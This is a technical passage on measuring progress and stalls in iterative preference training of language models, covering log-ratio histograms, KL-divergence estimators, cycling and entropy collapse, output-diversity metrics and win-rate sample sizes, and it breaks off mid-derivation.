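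The number format used for scoring can also shift a histogram. Yuan trained small add-on weights on top of a base model compressed to 4 bits, then scored the same weights on the uncompressed model. The average margin fell from 7.1 to 3.0, and the style pairs fell below the tool pairs, at 2.5 compared with 4.0. Two checkpoints scored in different formats could therefore show a shift, or a new pair of humps, that training didn't cause.

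With a refreshed reference, each round has its own zero point, so histograms from different rounds can't share an axis. Refreshing also hides displacement that builds up slowly. If a chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 in each of four rounds, every round's histogram shows a log-ratio of −5, although the total drop is 20. To follow the whole run, a developer can also score each iterate against the initial model, just for the plots.

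### Comparing trained, held-out and fresh pairs

Large margins on trained pairs and small ones on held-out pairs usually mean memorisation. The same gap can arise if the held-out pairs are shorter or their responses are harder to tell apart, so the developer should compare the lengths and the judge's score differences in the two sets before concluding that the model has memorised. Near-duplicate prompts across the two sets can shrink the gap and hide memorisation.

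A small gap between the margins on trained and held-out pairs doesn't show that training is going well either. In Yuan's runs, the average margin was 7.12 on trained pairs and 6.98 on held-out ones, so the model had learned a distinction that carried over to new examples. Yet its accuracy at sorting user requests into five categories, a task absent from the preference data, fell from 94% to 64%. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. An added loss term kept the chosen responses close to their original probability, so their histogram would have looked healthy too.

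Scoring known correct answers gave a better warning, though a rough one. Their log-probability per token fell by 1.47 on the sorting task, by 1.04 on a task that required structured tool calls, and by 0.15 on one that extracted facts from documents. Accuracy on these tasks fell by 30, 3.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. Both measures rank the tasks in the same order, but log-probability fell over two thirds as much on the tool-call task as on the sorting task, while accuracy fell only about a ninth as much.

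Held-out pairs from the same source are also an easy test. *RMGAP* (2026) measured how well reward models follow varied preferences. Scoring by the log-ratios of a DPO-trained Llama model ranked 55% of its pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The best dedicated 8-billion-parameter reward model it tested ranked about 70% correctly.

Even a correct ranking of old responses is weak evidence of what the model now writes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains that training does not directly raise the probability of good responses that are missing from the pairs. A pair can also have a positive margin while the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, as in the T-SPIN experiments.

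Fresh pairs reflect the model's current behaviour more closely, but their log-ratios need a different baseline. The model's own samples have a positive average log-ratio, equal to its KL divergence from the reference, so both histograms normally sit to the right of zero. The margin between the two responses is more useful. If it is clearly positive on held-out pairs but centred on zero for fresh ones, the model can rank its predecessor's answers but not its own. Either the fresh answers still differ in ways it hasn't learned, or they no longer differ enough to matter. Having the judge label the fresh pairs a second time helps distinguish these cases. If the new labels match the first, the model can still learn from another round on those pairs.

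## KL divergence between successive models

The KL divergence between successive models measures how much the last round changed the model's behaviour. It covers everything the models might write, so it is more general than a histogram of log-ratios, which covers only the responses that the developer chose to score. If successive models produce nearly the same distribution of outputs (distributional stasis), no evaluation of those outputs can find real progress. A large divergence shows that the model's behaviour changed, but the change may not be an improvement.

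### Estimating the divergence from samples

For a prompt x, the divergence of the new iterate from the previous one is

KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) = average of [log π_{t+1}(y|x) − log π_t(y|x)] over responses y sampled from π_{t+1}.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. The developer samples responses from the new model on a set of held-out prompts, computes each response's log-probability under both models, and averages the log-ratios. Sampling one response to each of many prompts usually gives a better estimate than sampling many responses to a few.

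KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the previous iterate refused a request 10% of the time and the new one never refuses, with its other answers in the same proportions as before. Then KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The reverse divergence, KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), is infinite because the new model gives zero probability to refusals that the old model sometimes produces. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) estimates the second divergence from the same samples as the first by weighting each sample by its probability ratio. But weighting can't recover a behaviour that never appears in the samples, so the developer should also sample from the old model to detect lost behaviours. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the matching formulas.

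Estimating KL divergence in either direction requires random samples from the right model for that direction. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that with tokens from any other source, the result estimates neither divergence. Preference pairs are unsuitable because a judge picked them as the best and worst of several responses. Responses sampled at a lower temperature are also unsuitable unless they are scored at that temperature.

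Because log-ratios add up over tokens, the divergence grows with response length. At 0.01 per token, it is 1 for 100-token responses and 5 for 500-token ones. As with the histograms, both the total and the per-token value are worth recording, along with the average length.

### Sampling error and lower-variance estimators

The standard error of the simple average is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by the square root of the number of samples. When two models are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the divergence. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true value then requires about 200/KL samples, which is 400 for a divergence of 0.5 but about 67,000 for one of 0.003. With fewer samples, the estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

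A popular alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, replaces each log-ratio ℓ with

ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1.

This quantity, often called k3, is never negative. The added part averages zero over the new model's samples and tends to be low when ℓ is high, so much of the noise cancels. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) confirms that k3 and the plain log-ratio both have the correct average, while another common choice, ℓ²/2, generally doesn't. For the first step of the three-response example below, k3 needs about 100 samples to reach 10% accuracy, while the plain log-ratio needs about 64,000.

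*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives this lower variance as the reason developers often prefer k3. But Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that k3 isn't guaranteed to reduce variance and that its variance can be unbounded. If a sampled response is 20 log units more probable under the old model, the term e^(−ℓ) is about 485 million, and this one sample dominates the estimate. This makes k3 safer for measuring small steps between iterates than for measuring the distance from the initial model after many rounds.

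Amini and colleagues' own estimator avoids the problem by using both models' full probability distributions over the next token. At each position in a sampled response, it calculates the exact divergence between the two distributions, then adds the results along the response. Suppose the new model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the old model gives each 0.5. The plain method records +0.18 or −0.22, depending on which word the new model samples, while the exact value is 0.020 either way. They prove that their estimator has the correct average and never has a higher variance than the plain one. In tests on GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive movie reviews, their estimator was the most stable of those they compared.

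### Comparing a model with itself

More samples don't remove numerical error. Two inference engines running the same weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text because they round differently or add numbers in a different order. The developer can measure this noise floor by estimating the divergence between an iterate and itself, using one engine to generate and score the responses and another to score them again. The true divergence is zero, so anything in the estimate beyond sampling error comes from numerical differences between the engines.

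The log-probabilities from Gao and Gao's trainer and generator differ by about 0.01 per token. If such differences behave like random noise, they produce an apparent divergence of about half their square, or 0.00005 per token. That adds up to 0.025 over a 500-token response, so a divergence of 0.02 between successive models would be hard to distinguish from none.

The self-comparison has to include every difference in software and settings that the real comparison has. If the pipeline scores each iterate in a different program, scoring one model twice in the same program with the same settings may give exactly zero and won't measure the error from switching programs. Scoring both iterates in the same program and number format usually lowers the noise floor. If the self-comparison is far above the expected rounding error, the pipeline probably has a bug, such as two programs formatting the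 prompt differently.

### Distance from the previous iterate and from the initial model

The divergence from the previous iterate measures how far one round moved the model, while the divergence from the initial model measures the net movement over all rounds. For small changes, divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the per-round divergences don't necessarily add up to the total. Ten equal steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.003, produce a divergence of about 0.3 from the initial model. Ten such steps in unrelated directions produce about 0.03. Comparing the divergence from the initial model with the sum of the per-round divergences therefore shows whether the rounds are moving the model in a consistent direction.

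| KL from the previous iterate | KL from the initial model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At the noise floor | Flat | The model has stopped moving, for any reason from a reached optimum to lost updates |
| Above the floor | Much larger than the sum of the steps | Rounds push in a consistent direction, good or bad |
| Above the floor | Close to the sum of the steps | Rounds push in unrelated directions, for example because noise drives Adam's steps |
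| Above the floor | Flat or falling | Rounds partly undo one another, or the model is circling |

If the reference model is fixed, the KL penalty may also cause the last pattern, because it can hold the model at a roughly constant distance from the starting model while its outputs still change.

### Why steps shrink on the way to an optimum

Under ideal conditions, the steps of iterative DPO must eventually die out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse a loop in which a fixed reward r determines the judge's preferences, the reference model is refreshed each round, and every round reaches its exact optimum. Each round then multiplies the probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescales. Let π* be the policy with the highest possible average reward. Substituting the update into the divergence gives

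KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − (1/β) × [average reward of π* − average reward of π_{t+1}].

The bracket can't be negative, because no policy scores higher than π*. So each round brings the model closer to π* by at least the divergence between the old and new models. The sum of these divergences over all rounds therefore can't exceed the initial distance to π*. If the initial model gives the single best response a probability of 1%, that limit is log 100, or about 4.6.

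The result holds for the reward-maximising policy, which puts all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. The paper instead defines π* as the distribution proportional to exp(r), and the argument fails for that target. At β = 1, a model that starts with equal probabilities reaches this distribution in the first round and moves past it in the second.

The steps can grow early in a run that still converges. Suppose there are two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, β = 0.5, and the better response starts with a probability of 1%. Its probability rises to 7%, 36%, 80%, 97% and 99.6% over five rounds, and the KL divergences between successive models are 0.08, 0.34, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.02. If the steps stay the same size for many rounds, at least one of the assumptions has probably failed. The judge may be changing, or the finite set of pairs may push the model in a different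 direction each round.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for SPIN, which trains a model toward a set of demonstrations. With exact optimization and β of at least 1, each round multiplies the divergence of the demonstrations from the model by at most 1 − 1/β, so at β = 5 the divergence falls by at least a fifth per round. The condition on β matters because at β = 0.1 an exact update would overshoot so far that every gap in relative log-probability between the model and the demonstrations would change sign and become nine times as large. Real SPIN runs at β = 0.1 presumably avoid this by stopping well short of each round's optimum.

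### Winning every round while going in a circle

The contraction result needs a fixed reward. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption and let the judge's preferences form any pattern, including a circle. For IPO with a fully refreshed reference, they derive the update

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(w_t(y)/β),

where w_t(y) is the probability that response y beats a random response from the current model. (They write β for the inverse of the β used here, which makes no difference at β = 1.) The score w_t depends on the current model, so the target moves whenever the model does.

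Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. The model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A beats a response sampled from the model with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.38 for B and 0.58 for C. At β = 1, the update multiplies the three probabilities by 1.716, 1.462 and 1.786. After rescaling to sum to 1, they are 0.519, 0.265 and 0.216.

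The new model beats the old one 50.6% of the time, and the step's divergence is 0.003. Repeating the update gives the following:

| Round | A | B | C | KL from previous iterate | Win rate over previous iterate | KL from initial model | Win rate over initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.519 | 0.265 | 0.216 | 0.003 | 50.6% | 0.003 | 50.6% |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.234 | 0.238 | 0.003 | 50.6% | 0.012 | 51.2% |
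| 5 | 0.486 | 0.171 | 0.343 | 0.004 | 50.8% | 0.07 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 0.277 | 0.176 | 0.547 | 0.004 | 50.9% | 0.29 | 53.4% |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.006 | 51.1% | 0.36 | 50.5% |
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.594 | 0.261 | 0.006 | 51.2% | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| 25 | 0.329 | 0.560 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 51.5% | 0.15 | 45.5% |
| 29 | 0.579 | 0.322 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 51.8% | 0.04 | 49.2% |

Each model beats its predecessor, by a margin that generally grows, but after 29 rounds the model is almost back where it began and loses slightly to the initial model. For the first ten rounds, the run looks like steady progress even against the initial model. At that point, the KL divergence from the initial model is about seven times the sum of the divergences between successive models, a sign that the updates are moving in a consistent direction. By round 29, the divergences between successive models add up to about 0.16,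 but the divergence from the initial model is only 0.04.

Beating the previous iterate is automatic under this update. Taking logarithms and averaging under the two models gives

win rate over the previous iterate − 1/2 = β × [KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})].

The right-hand side is positive whenever the model changes. In the first round it is 0.0031 + 0.0031 = 0.0062, which matches the 50.6% win rate. With exact updates, this win rate therefore gives no information beyond the divergence. Real training is inexact, so a model can also lose to its predecessor, but a series of wins is still weak evidence of lasting progress. Comparing new iterates with several older ones would reveal the circle.

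The loop also affects what a convergence proof guarantees. Li and colleagues' main convergence theorem, for a related training game, applies to the average of all iterates, not to the last one, which a developer would normally keep. In the example, the first 29 models, including the starting one, average 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33. This is close to an even mix, but no single model is that balanced.

Keeping part of the initial model in the reference can stop the circling. Chen and colleagues form the reference by averaging the log-probabilities of the latest iterate, with weight α, and a fixed model, with weight 1 − α. If the fixed model gives A, B and C equal probability, their theorem guarantees convergence from any start when α is below about 0.65. The even mix becomes unstable above about 0.973. Between these values, a model that starts near the even mix spirals in toward it, but the theorem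 doesn't guarantee convergence from every start. Drawing some of the compared responses from a fixed source also helps, but when the reference is fully refreshed, this can't stabilise the example unless all the responses come from that source.

In simulations with preference tables from human ratings, tables with cycles produced wider swings on average when the reference followed the latest model more closely. The size of the swings varied widely between tables, so a cycle in the preferences doesn't always produce visible cycling in the model.

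### Collapse onto one response

When the preferences have a consistent order, the steps can instead shrink toward zero because the model has concentrated on one response. Chen and colleagues prove that with a fully refreshed reference and a strict enough order, the model eventually becomes more concentrated every round, until nearly all its probability is on the top response. They call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. In the contraction result, this same endpoint is the optimum. The concentration may do little harm on a math problem with one correct answer, but if the judge slightly prefers one short story, the model ends up writing only that story when asked for one.

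A partly anchored reference keeps the model from collapsing completely, but it restrains the model less than one might expect. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the update shows that the loop settles where a single round with a penalty of β(1 − α) would, given the same comparison responses. If 90% of the reference follows the latest iterate (α = 0.9), the loop ends up where a single round with a β ten times smaller would. In the simulations, raising α drove the model's entropy close to zero on consistently ordered tables.

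The KL divergence between successive models approaches zero both when a model collapses and when it settles on a healthy mix of answers, so the developer also needs to measure output diversity.

### Models that reproduce themselves

A loop can also stop changing the model because the training data already match the model's behavior. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, the researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they called "bliss", and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no additional effect. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength on a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted the trait as growing if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

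Under supervised fine-tuning, each cycle restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the previous model's answers. The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait stayed roughly level for 20 cycles. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in the data. In one setting, the optimism trait grew with 24 initial examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

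A model trained on enough of its predecessor's unfiltered answers learns to write similar ones, so the KL divergence between successive models can be small from the start. Because no judge has selected the answers for quality, this small divergence is not evidence that training has reached an optimum.

When DPO runs carried the weights over from one cycle to the next, traits grew reliably and in some runs reached an extreme. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so every label favoured whatever had changed since the start. In runs that restarted from the initial weights each cycle, traits grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

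Quality declined somewhat as the traits grew. In a representative DPO run, the judge's coherence score fell only slightly, but average sentence length had dropped sharply by the fourth cycle. One bliss model eventually wrote strings of short, repetitive reassurances. The study tracked trait scores instead of divergence between iterates, but a run like this would presumably move steadily away from its initial model, as a run that was learning something useful would.

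### Fixed and refreshed references in math training

Xiong, Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference on a task with a reliable checker in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). They trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, an open-weight model from Google, for three rounds to solve math problems over several turns while running Python code. Each preference pair had one solution with the correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. The study used GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and MATH, which has competition problems.

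| Training | Reference model | β | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Three rounds of preference training | Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Three rounds of preference training | Refreshed | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Three rounds of preference training | Refreshed | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Three rounds of preference training | Refreshed | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

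At β = 0.1, refreshing the reference added 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. With 1,319 and 5,000 test problems, both differences are about three standard errors, so they are unlikely to come from chance in the choice of problems. A developer who saw only the fixed-reference run might have mistaken its small gains for the most that training with the checker could achieve.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in objectives. A fixed reference penalises the model's total distance from its starting point, while a refreshed one penalises only the movement within each round. But they report results for the fixed reference only at β = 0.1. Three refreshed rounds at that value allow about as much total drift as one round at β = 0.033, so a fixed reference with a smaller β might have closed some of the gap.

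Larger steps didn't always help. At β = 0.01, the model improved most in the first round but gained less in the next two. The researchers attribute this to a rapid loss of diversity, which left fewer varied solutions to learn from. A large first step followed by small ones can therefore mean that the model's solutions have become too similar to provide much training signal, rather than that the model is nearing the best policy.

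Letting the model drift can be harmful when the labels are less reliable. In *TPMM-DPO*, the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels at random and updated the reference model each round. The win rate of ordinary iterative DPO peaked in the second round and fell in the third. To address this, they merged the weights of all the iterates so far and used the result as the next reference model. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) update the reference only when the divergence passes a set threshold.

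## Output diversity as a warning sign

Measuring how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary can distinguish a collapsed model from one that has settled on a healthy mix. It also gives an early indication of how useful the next round's pairs will be, because they come from those answers. If all the samples for a prompt are alike, the prompt yields no useful pair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) adds that a narrow set of candidates gives an incomplete picture of what the reward model prefers. But diversity can also fall because the model has stopped making mistakes.

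### Four measures that disagree

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams across all samples for a prompt, usually divided by the total number of n-grams, and averaged over several values of n. For embedding diversity, a separate model turns each response into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. On math problems, a developer can also count distinct final answers or solution methods. Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k samples is correct.

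Suppose tickets cost $4 each, and Sam buys 3 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday. A model gives four answers to the question of what Sam spends:

- A: 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32
- B: Sam bought eight tickets at four dollars apiece, spending 32
- C: 3 × 4 = 12, 5 × 4 = 20, and 12 + 20 = 32
- D: 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 + 4 = 12

The table compares A with each of the others, using single words and symbols as the n-grams. The embedding column is a guess at what a typical embedding model would give.

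| Pair | Distinct share of words and symbols | Embedding distance | Method | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | Moderate | Same | Same |
| A and C | 0.41 | Small | Different | Same |
| A and D | 0.45 | Very small | Different | Different |

A and B have the highest n-gram score even though they contain the same solution. A and D are almost the same text, but they are the only pair in the table that an answer checker can use for training. Pass@4 is 1 for this prompt, and it would still be 1 if the model had written A four times.

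With an answer checker, a prompt yields a pair when at least one of its k samples is right and at least one is wrong. The share of prompts that yield a pair is therefore pass@k minus the share on which all k samples are right. Two models with 50% accuracy can differ widely in this share. If a model has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt at every prompt, pass@4 is about 94%, all four samples are right on about 6% of prompts, and about 88% of prompts yield a pair. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, pass@4 is 50% and no prompt yields a pair.

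### Accuracy up, diversity down

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave an early account of diversity falling while scores rose in *Progress or Regress?*. They trained three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, math and coding. One method repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, another repeated DPO, and a third alternated the two. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after initial fine-tuning. Its best later scores were 68.9% with iterative fine-tuning, 71.0% with iterative DPO and 72.8% with the alternating method. Across models and tasks, gains tended to level off or reverse slightly after four or five rounds.

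The researchers then drew 50 samples per problem from each Mistral iterate. Syntactic diversity (distinct n-grams), semantic diversity (embeddings) and, for math, logical diversity (the share of distinct equations) all fell over the rounds. Iterative DPO kept slightly more semantic diversity than iterative fine-tuning. Diversity fell among correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so fewer mistakes can't fully explain the decline.

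Wu and colleagues also collected the problems that a later iterate solved but the first fine-tuned model had missed, and gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The math results support this better than the general knowledge results, because the general knowledge test is multiple choice with five options, and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

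Falling diversity didn't always come with worse generalization. Diversity fell under all three methods during training on GSM8K. Iterative DPO still improved accuracy on algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset, mostly on the easier ones, while the other two methods lowered it.

### The stage at which diversity disappears

Much of the diversity loss can happen before preference training starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the weights from every training stage. The comparison used 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

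| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% on average but were far less accurate than the Think models.

The Think models learned from the outputs of two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the narrow data caused the early collapse in diversity, which left little for DPO to remove. The comparison isn't clean, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and the two lines also used different preference pairs. Each line had only one DPO stage, so the study doesn't show what repeated rounds would do, but it gives developers a reason to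 measure diversity before the first round, since a model may have little diversity left by then.

The choice of diversity measure matters because wording can stay varied while content becomes more uniform. On creative writing, the Think line's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model used more varied wording for more similar stories. *REI* (2026) found a similar pattern while training models to propose research ideas. Their wording narrowed only slightly as the ideas drifted toward a single category.

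Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, to find out how much of the loss came from removing errors. The share of the original drop that remained was 83% on IFEval, 57–64% on math, 38% on the coding test MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, another coding test, where most of the lost diversity had consisted of wrong programs.

### Testing whether restored diversity helps

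If lost diversity causes stalls, selecting pairs that preserve it should make later rounds gain more. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed only how DPO's pairs are selected. Its method, DivPO, uses the most unusual high-scoring response as the chosen one and the most typical low-scoring response as the rejected one. With a 30% threshold and scores from 0 to 10 for a prompt, the chosen response must score at least 7 and the rejected one at most 3.

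In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random persona with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The researchers trained it on fresh samples at every step, then generated 10,000 personas. On average, 8.5% of the values were unique after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. When the task was to list five keywords for a story, the keywords were 74.6% more diverse after DivPO with a 30% threshold than after DPO, but the reward score was 6.4% lower.

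DivPO preserves diversity, but these experiments don't test whether later rounds benefit from it. On the persona task, the reward only checked that the output had the right format. Both methods passed at least 99.8% of the time, so extra diversity could barely raise that score.

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) came much closer to a direct test in *DIVE*. They trained Mistral-7B for six rounds of DPO, with an added loss term that raised the probability of correct solutions. The ordinary version built pairs from the current model's samples. The full DIVE method also kept samples from earlier rounds, removed outliers and then picked correct and incorrect solutions that differed as much as possible from one another. The table shows the best round of each run with 50 samples per question.

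| Test | Method | Embedding diversity, correct answers | Accuracy with one sample | Pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | DIVE | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH | Ordinary | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH | DIVE | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Diversity among correct answers was 43% higher on GSM8K and 20% higher on MATH, but accuracy hardly changed. The standard error on GSM8K is about 1.2 points. Every MATH score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems and a standard error of around two points. All the methods typically peaked between rounds four and six, so the extra diversity didn't noticeably delay the plateau.

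This may be because DIVE mostly adds variety within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. If the model always solves a question, it still produces no new mistakes to learn from, however varied its solutions are. Reusing old samples can supply some mistakes, but the model may no longer make them.

Two studies of other training methods are more encouraging. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on its own correct solutions for nine rounds. With fixed settings, the share of problems for which the model sampled several different correct solutions rose and then fell, while accuracy gains shrank. Their method instead picks a sampling temperature and reward threshold each round, aiming for enough distinct correct solutions per problem. With it, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 53.8% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 27.8% on MATH, and kept improving after the other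 methods had slowed. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% and 25.0%. The method also selects for the number and quality of solutions, so the gain can't be credited to variety alone.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies question diversity in a setup where one model writes math problems and another learns to solve them by reinforcement learning. With the existing method, R-Zero, the average math score reached 49.1 in round three but fell to 42.9 by round five. GPT-4o judged 71% of R-Zero's new questions equivalent to earlier ones at first, and 84% later. R-Zero already penalised similar wording, but only within a batch. *R-Diverse* penalised questions that needed the same solution procedure as earlier ones, and mixed in some old questions. Its score kept rising and reached 52.6 in round five, compared with 49.9 without the penalty for repeating earlier rounds.

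This is the best evidence that restoring diversity can prolong improvement, and it could matter for self-rewarding runs, where a model also writes new prompts. It is less informative about runs that reuse a fixed set of human-written prompts.

### What else changes the scores

Response length is a common source of error in measuring diversity, so a preference run that makes answers longer can seem to make them less diverse. Longer texts reuse common words, which lowers their share of distinct n-grams even when the content is just as varied, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), scores of this kind correlated strongly with length, while scores based on pairwise similarity correlated only moderately.

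*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes dividing the number of distinct words by the number expected from random draws. Karouzos and colleagues apply this correction as if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. With 100,000 possible tokens and 3,200 tokens of output, it changes the score by less than 2%, far too little to offset the repetition in ordinary language. Comparing samples cut to the same length is safer.

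Length can also distort training. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented DivPO for short stories and found that the chosen responses were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs may learn to write less. The paper's alternative limits the length difference within a pair to five words.

The share of unique values depends on the number of samples, because later samples increasingly repeat earlier ones. In DivPO's persona results, the share was 24.1% for the starting model and 20.4% for the model trained with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. But these percentages cover only outputs with a valid format, which made up just 45.5% of the starting model's 10,000 outputs. The starting model produced about 1,100 different values in 4,550 valid outputs, and the DPO model produced about 2,030 in 9,925, so the percentages don't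 show that DPO reduced diversity. Ordinary DPO on fresh samples did reduce it, to about 850 different values in nearly 10,000 outputs.

Lowering the sampling temperature reduces diversity without any training. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, two samples differ 32% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the samples differ 11% of the time. A method that adjusts the temperature each round, as B-STaR does, needs a separate diversity test at a fixed temperature.

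Formatting can have an equally large effect. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same requests both as plain text and inside the usual chat template, which marks the speakers' turns. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, embedding diversity on one story-completion task was 0.38 with plain text and 0.19 with the template. Diversity was also lower with the template for most other combinations of model and task.

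Karouzos and colleagues report that removing the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore diversity in their outputs. Results varied by task, however, and diversity on news summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The quality of those summaries fell sharply, so the increase may partly reflect new errors.

Which differences are useful depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts tasks into eight categories, including some where similar answers are expected. As a model improves, its final answers to a question with one right answer should vary less, although several solution methods may remain valid. In DIVE's experiments, diversity among correct answers fell by 43.8% on the easiest questions and by 19.7% on the hardest.

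### When lower diversity leads to a stall

Lower diversity threatens the next round when it removes differences that the judge could have scored. When the judge is an answer checker, this matters most on prompts the model still often gets wrong. If its samples converge on the same wrong answer, pass@k falls on those prompts and they stop yielding pairs. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer for every model. They attribute this to models converging on the misconception. Drawing more samples would rarely give such a model a correct response to learn from.

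If diversity drops mainly for prompts the model has learned to solve, the model is improving. To distinguish this from a harmful drop, developers can use a fixed set of training prompts and track the share with no correct samples and the share with only correct samples over the rounds. Growth in the first share is a warning, while growth in the second is a reason to switch to harder prompts.

Open-ended tasks have no such clear division. Stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, although embedding diversity had fallen by 63%. The study did not include further training to test whether this loss of diversity would limit later gains.

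It is unclear whether low diversity causes plateaus in iterative DPO or only appears alongside them. DIVE found no clear benefit from restoring diversity, but it tested one model on two math datasets, and pass@50 on GSM8K was already near its ceiling. A stronger test would start two runs from the same iterate, match their preference pairs for number, length and quality, and vary only the diversity over several rounds. It would also need an open-ended task, where many good answers exist and collapsing onto one could do more harm.

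## Evaluations too coarse to detect progress

Developers often use the win rate to judge whether a run has stalled. A flat win rate may mean that the model has stopped improving, or that the evaluation has too few usable comparisons to detect improvement. Developers also sometimes mistake a rising win rate for progress when it is rising because the answers have become longer.

### How many prompts a gain requires

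Suppose an LLM judge compares two iterates on N prompts and is given each pair of answers in both orders. Its choice flips with the order on a fraction ρ of the prompts, and it declares a tie on a fraction τ. The indecisive rate is η = ρ + τ, which leaves n = (1 − η)N decisive comparisons. If the new iterate is no better than the old one, it should win about half of these. Let the new iterate's true share of decisive wins be 1/2 + Δ.

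With two equally good models, the observed share varies around one half with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore calls the new iterate better only if its share exceeds 1/2 by 1.96 × 0.5/√n. If the gain is real, the observed share varies around 1/2 + Δ with a standard deviation of √(0.25 − Δ²)/√n. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true share must lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above it:

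Δ = [0.98 + 0.84√(0.25 − Δ²)] / √n.

Solving for n and dividing by the decisive fraction gives the number of prompts:

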